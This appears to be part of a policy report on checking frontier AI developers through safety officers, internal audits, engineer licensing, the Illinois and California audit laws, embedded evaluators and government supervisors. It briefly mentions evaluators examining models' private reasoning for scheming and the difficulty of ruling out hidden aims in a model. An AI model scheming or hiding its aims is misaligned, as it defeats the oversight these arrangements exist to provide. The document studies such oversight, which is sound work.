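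| The systems around it | Whether monitoring would catch misuse or theft | Moderately | Medium |
| Governance | Whether the right people approve a release | Slowly | Low |

A company that audited only the cheapest level could be badly misled. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit agency Equifax, which had risk registers and incident policies in 2017 but left a known security flaw unpatched, and hackers exploited it.

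An entirely in-house audit team knows the company and keeps its secrets inside, but outsiders may not trust the results. An outside firm can start quickly and looks more independent, but it needs access to those secrets and understands the systems less well. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixture, in which a permanent head of audit brings in specialists and decides what each one sees. A developer could also change its approach over time. The British bank Monzo began with a fully outsourced audit function and had moved most of the work in-house by 2024. Anyone who transfers from the safety team to the audit team should wait before auditing controls they helped to design.

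Timing audits is harder because companies usually audit their riskiest areas once a year, but Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major frontier releases at about 110 days. A developer would release about three more models before the auditors came back. Even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks, or up to half the gap between releases. Gomez and colleagues suggest yearly audits for governance, more frequent audits for the areas that change fastest, and automated checks on systems such as access controls.

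The auditors also need access to more than policies and procedures, which show only whether a control looks sound on paper. To learn whether staff follow it, they need interviews, incident records and often the technical logs. A developer can limit the security risk of this access by restricting how much an auditor sees and for how long. OpenAI did this when it let the evaluator Apollo Research examine the private reasoning of two of its models for signs of scheming.

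The proposal draws on auditing standards and examples from other industries, so it is more useful for identifying the options than for judging how well they would work at an AI developer. Its main safeguard is the reporting line to the board, but the evidence that this works is weak. The auditors in Rose's study lowered their ratings of fraud risk when they had to report to the audit committee. The regulator would also see the findings only if the board shared them. A law could require the board to do so, but the auditors might then be less frank, as the drug industry warned the FDA.

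### Licensed engineers

The third proposal, Sharma's *Setting a Higher Bar* (2023), would require AI engineers to hold a licence, as doctors and civil engineers do. A body of AI engineers would decide who needed a licence, what training it required and what counted as acceptable practice. Anyone could report an engineer to a professional tribunal, which could impose a fine or revoke the licence. People harmed by bad engineering could sue for malpractice.

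Sharma thinks a licence would protect engineers from their managers. An engineer ordered to skip a safety check could answer that she might lose her right to work, much as a Qualified Person can. That risk raises the penalty for silence (P) in the reporting condition, and a profession with a duty to the public should also raise the weight of conscience and standing (C). Sharma expects employers to buy the malpractice insurance, which would give them a reason not to push engineers into taking risks. But engineers would then seldom pay for their own mistakes, so the threat of losing the licence would have to be the main deterrent.

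Sharma's longer article gives a good example of what licensing could prevent. Developers built hundreds of AI tools to help hospitals with COVID-19, some in four weeks. According to Sharma, later studies found basic errors in how the developers had trained or tested the tools, and concluded that none were ready for patients. An exam could have screened out people who made such errors, because experts already agree that they are errors. But an exam can't test engineers on the hardest questions at a frontier developer, such as how to rule out hidden aims in a model, if nobody knows the answers.

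Sharma replies that professional standards always start crude. Medicine and law first prohibited the worst practices and developed detailed guidelines later, and AI already has some methods worth requiring, such as testing a model by attacking it. This is a fair argument for a minimum standard. But malpractice law would compare engineers with their peers, so if the whole industry tested its models badly, an engineer who did the same would meet the standard.

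The profession would have its own independence problem. Most people who understand frontier models work for a handful of companies or might like to. An engineer on a tribunal could be judging the practices of a future employer. Sharma argues that licensed engineers could leave and start their own firms, but few could afford to train a frontier model.

None of these three proposals would require an officer who is approved by a regulator and must report to the authorities, as a British bank's money laundering officer must. A legislature that wanted AI developers to have such an officer could borrow most of the rules from other sectors.

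### Yearly audits in Illinois

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers, meaning those with yearly revenue above $500 million (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The governor signed the law in July 2026, and the audits begin in 2028.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer hires the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see whatever is reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict the auditor's notes and copies. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, including the requirement that the developer follow its own safety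 framework.

The audit report must also assess how the company designates and empowers the senior staff responsible for compliance. This could make the audit a useful check on in-house officers. A good auditor would ask how much time the officers have and what they can decide without permission.

Payment by the client remains a problem because the ban on result-based fees covers only the current audit. Suppose an audit earns a firm $3 million a year, and a critical report lowers its chance of keeping the client from 90 to 60 percent. With these invented numbers, the critical report costs the firm $900,000 in expected fees for the next year alone. The Gujarat trial also gave its pollution auditors a fixed fee, but it stopped factories from choosing and paying them.

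Illinois could go further in the same direction with few administrative changes. Levi and colleagues note that the state can already charge large developers fees to cover the cost of administering the Act. If the legislature let the state use such fees to pay auditors, the state could also choose the auditors.

The state will see less than the auditor, because it gets a redacted copy of the report from the developer within 30 days and the audit provisions do not entitle it to the full version. A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the first penalty is at most 0.2 percent of that revenue.

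### Auditors in California

California has set rules for auditors but does not require any developer to hire one. According to Mondaq's summary of two laws the state adopted in September 2026, AB 1405 will allow only registered auditors to assess the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law, starting in 2029. These auditors may not review their own earlier work or use anyone who was responsible for the matter under review at the company in the previous 12 months.

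The other law, SB 813, creates a higher tier of "independent verification organizations", which the state designates for their expertise in AI risks. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), these organisations may charge market rates to the companies they assess, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. The state must also work out how to suspend or remove those that lose their independence.

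Sen. Jerry McNerney's office describes the SB 813 scheme as voluntary. A developer's main incentive to take part is that the audit counts as relevant, but not conclusive, evidence if someone sues over harm from its model. This also gives the developer a reason to choose an auditor who is likely to be lenient.

Governor Gavin Newsom then asked a panel of experts to propose stronger measures and consider whether to place independent monitors inside AI companies, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. The recommendations came out in November. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state would license the verification organisations and consider assigning them to developers itself. The organisations would also have to give regulators their unredacted findings, according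 to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

Having the state assign auditors is the most valuable of these ideas, because auditors would no longer fear losing a client. Developers would apparently still pay the auditors, since the panel also suggests a surcharge on the fees, though this matters less if a developer cannot switch auditors. The recommendations are not binding, but legislators can introduce bills from December 7.

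Brundage and colleagues had already proposed several similar safeguards, including standard contracts that stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor. They also want an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the body that oversees the accountants of American listed companies. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that would carry out the audits, such as METR and Apollo Research. These contributors stand to gain more from additional auditing than from stricter supervision of auditors, so their support for stricter supervision deserves extra weight.

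Congress could overturn the states' choices. If it passes the package that includes the FRONTIER Act, the Illinois audits might end before they begin.

### Outside assessors with employee access

Some outside evaluators now work almost like staff. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

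Embedded assessors have much of an in-house officer's access, and the developer doesn't control their promotion. Anthropic compared its arrangement to American regulators' practice of placing examiners in banks. Unlike those examiners, whom a bank cannot send away, these assessors are there because the developer agreed to have them. According to CalMatters, METR's Rif Saurous told a California Senate hearing that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers so that the work would continue. This testimony is convincing because it was against METR's interest to give it.

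A developer's right to redact can also matter more than the lack of a veto, as Anthropic's cuts to METR's November report showed. A regulator that wanted to rely on embedded assessors would need their unredacted reports and a rule that only the regulator could end their access.

Expertise is scarce here too. METR is on both companies' lists, so if its assessors tend to overlook a kind of problem, they may miss it at both.

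### Continuous government supervision

A regulator could instead put its own people in charge. Peter Wills argued in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025) for a government supervisor with the power to delay, change or reverse the release of a frontier model. Such supervisors can demand almost any document, question staff and attend internal meetings. They monitor a company all year rather than only during inspections, so they can notice risks that arise while the company is still using a model internally.

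In 2014 the US Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest bank groups. Only three to six American companies work at the frontier of AI development, so supervising them with teams of the same size would take between 45 and 120 people. That is affordable, particularly if the developers pay through a levy, but it may be hard to find that many people who understand frontier models and will work for a government salary.

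Supervisors who spend their days with a company's staff may come to see things the company's way. They depend on the staff's cooperation and could one day earn far more by joining them. Much of their work is confidential, so the public may not notice if they become too lenient. Wills's remedies include moving supervisors to another company at least every five years, making them wait several years before taking a job with a company they supervised, and having other organisations review their work.

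These rules are sensible, but each has a drawback. Rotating supervisors loses some of the knowledge that made continuous supervision worthwhile. A three-year ban on joining a developer might deter specialists from working for the regulator, because their expertise could be out of date by the time the ban ends.

Supervision also leaves in-house officers with plenty to do. Bank supervisors mostly assess whether a bank manages its own risks properly, and look deeper when something seems wrong. Even a team of 20 could read only a small part of what a frontier developer produces, so the company's staff would still choose much of what the team saw.

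| Arrangement | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | Power over a release | Main threat to independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named executive | Developer | Developer | None | Employer controls the post |
| Internal audit | Developer | Developer | None, but can warn the board | Capture by senior managers |
| Licensed engineers | Developer, from licence holders | Developer | Can refuse to break professional standards | Few employers |
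| Illinois auditors | Developer | Developer | None | Hope of being rehired |
| California verification organisations | Developer, from a state list | Developer | None | Hope of being rehired |
| Embedded assessors | Agreement with the developer | Varies | None | Access depends on the developer |
| Government supervisors | Government | Government, perhaps through a levy | Can delay or reverse it | Capture by the industry |

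### In-house officers compared with outsiders

The argument for an in-house officer is that she can see more than an outside auditor, and sooner. She already has security clearance, so the company can give her access while still protecting its secrets. She can question a test while colleagues are still designing it, whereas a yearly auditor might read about it ten months later. Because she is there every day, she may also hear about an abandoned experiment that was never recorded. Brundage and colleagues accept that outside auditors cannot yet provide the highest levels of assurance, which would rule out serious deception by the company.

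Boeing's representatives had all these advantages, but the FAA did not hear about the ten-second simulator test from them. An officer's access helps the regulator only if she passes on what she learns, and her employer can discourage that in several ways. Embedded assessors now have some of the same access but a different employer, which weakens the case for in-house officers more than any audit law does.

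Critics can also point out that AI safety officers do not belong to an established profession. A Qualified Person has a register, a code and colleagues elsewhere to consult. But outside auditors have the same problem. In an opinion article in The Korea Times, James and Chase Malackowski argue that Illinois has required an audit from a profession that does not exist. Accounting firms know how to check a company against written rules, and AI evaluators know how to test models, but neither group has yet combined the two skills. The Malackowskis run an AI assurance company and would profit from a new profession, but their description of the gap is accurate. They overstate the Act's ban, which covers financial interests, when they claim that it also excludes evaluators with research ties to a developer.

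There is also no agreed standard for a safe model, so an officer who certified a model as safe would be applying her employer's thresholds. Illinois auditors will be in much the same position, since they will check whether a developer followed its own framework. A government supervisor could set its own standard, but it would face the same scientific uncertainty.

The lack of a profession and a standard is therefore a reason to build both, but a weak reason to prefer outsiders. The main difference between the in-house officer and the others is that her employer controls her, and a regulator can take over part of that control. Regulators can also use in-house officers and outsiders together. Auditors, assessors and supervisors all depend on records and explanations from the developer's staff, so they would do their jobs better if one of those staff were free to be candid.

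### One officer at one developer

Suppose a regulator with the necessary legal powers wants a safety officer at a developer that makes four major releases a year. It could divide the seven levers like this:

| Lever | Rule | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The company proposes someone with no other role there. The regulator interviews her and can refuse | Company and regulator |
| Pay | A fixed cash salary for a single five-year term, with no bonus. She sells any shares in the company before she starts | Independent directors, with the regulator's consent |
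| Dismissal | Only for misconduct or inability, after the regulator has heard her side in private | Independent directors |
| Power to stop | No release without her signature. Her refusal lasts ten working days, and the regulator can extend it | Officer, then regulator |
| Reporting | Monthly meetings with the independent directors, without executives. She must tell the regulator within three days if she refuses to sign or managers reject her written objection | Set by law |
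| Personal liability | She loses her approval for a knowingly false or reckless signature, but not for an honest mistake or a check she requested and was denied | Regulator |
| Checks on her work | The regulator repeats the most important tests for every release, using fees from developers | Regulator |

The officer would also need about ten staff and a budget that executives could not cut during the year, or she might end up like the mortuary's designated individuals. Because she serves a single term, she never has to hope for reappointment. She will still need another job afterwards, and developers may not want to hire someone who has blocked releases, so she should get a year's salary when she leaves, whatever she decided in the post.

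The ten-day limit is a compromise. If delay costs the company $2 million per working day, a full hold costs it $20 million, which is enough to make it want a lenient officer. That is why the regulator needs a say in her appointment. A hold with no limit would give the company a much stronger incentive to choose someone lenient.

The following example, again with invented numbers, shows how the design might work for one release. In April, before testing begins, the company files its thresholds with the regulator. One is that the model must complete no more than 10 percent of a set of simulated cyberattacks without human help. In May it completes 14 out of 100. The head of research discovers that solutions to six of those 14 tasks were already on the internet, and argues that those six should not count. That would leave 8 successes out of 94, or 8.5 percent, which is under the limit.

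He may well be right. But the company can't change the test for this model once the results are in, so the officer refuses to sign and sends the regulator both sides of the argument. Her salary is fixed, so she loses nothing immediately by refusing. The regulator's team writes 50 new tasks and runs them on the same version of the model, which completes six, or 12 percent. A true rate of either 8.5 or 14 percent could easily produce that result. To tell the two apart with reasonable confidence, the team would need nearly 200 new tasks. It is unlikely to write that many in ten working days, so it has to decide on incomplete evidence whether to extend the hold, perhaps until the company adds stronger filters against hacking.

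If the threshold had been vaguer, as many developers' thresholds are, and the officer had honestly found the head of research convincing, she would have signed. The regulator's 12 percent would not have proved her wrong, and with four releases a year, it would take a very long time to learn whether she tended to give the company the benefit of the doubt.

The remaining weak point is therefore the safety officer's sincere judgement in borderline cases. She probably comes from the same small field as the people she checks, and may share their belief that the world is safer if their company stays ahead. Her fixed salary will not remove that bias, just as a flat fee did not remove bias in the valuation experiments. Better tests would help more than further rules about her job. If the company had kept 200 unpublished tasks in reserve, she would have had much less to judge.
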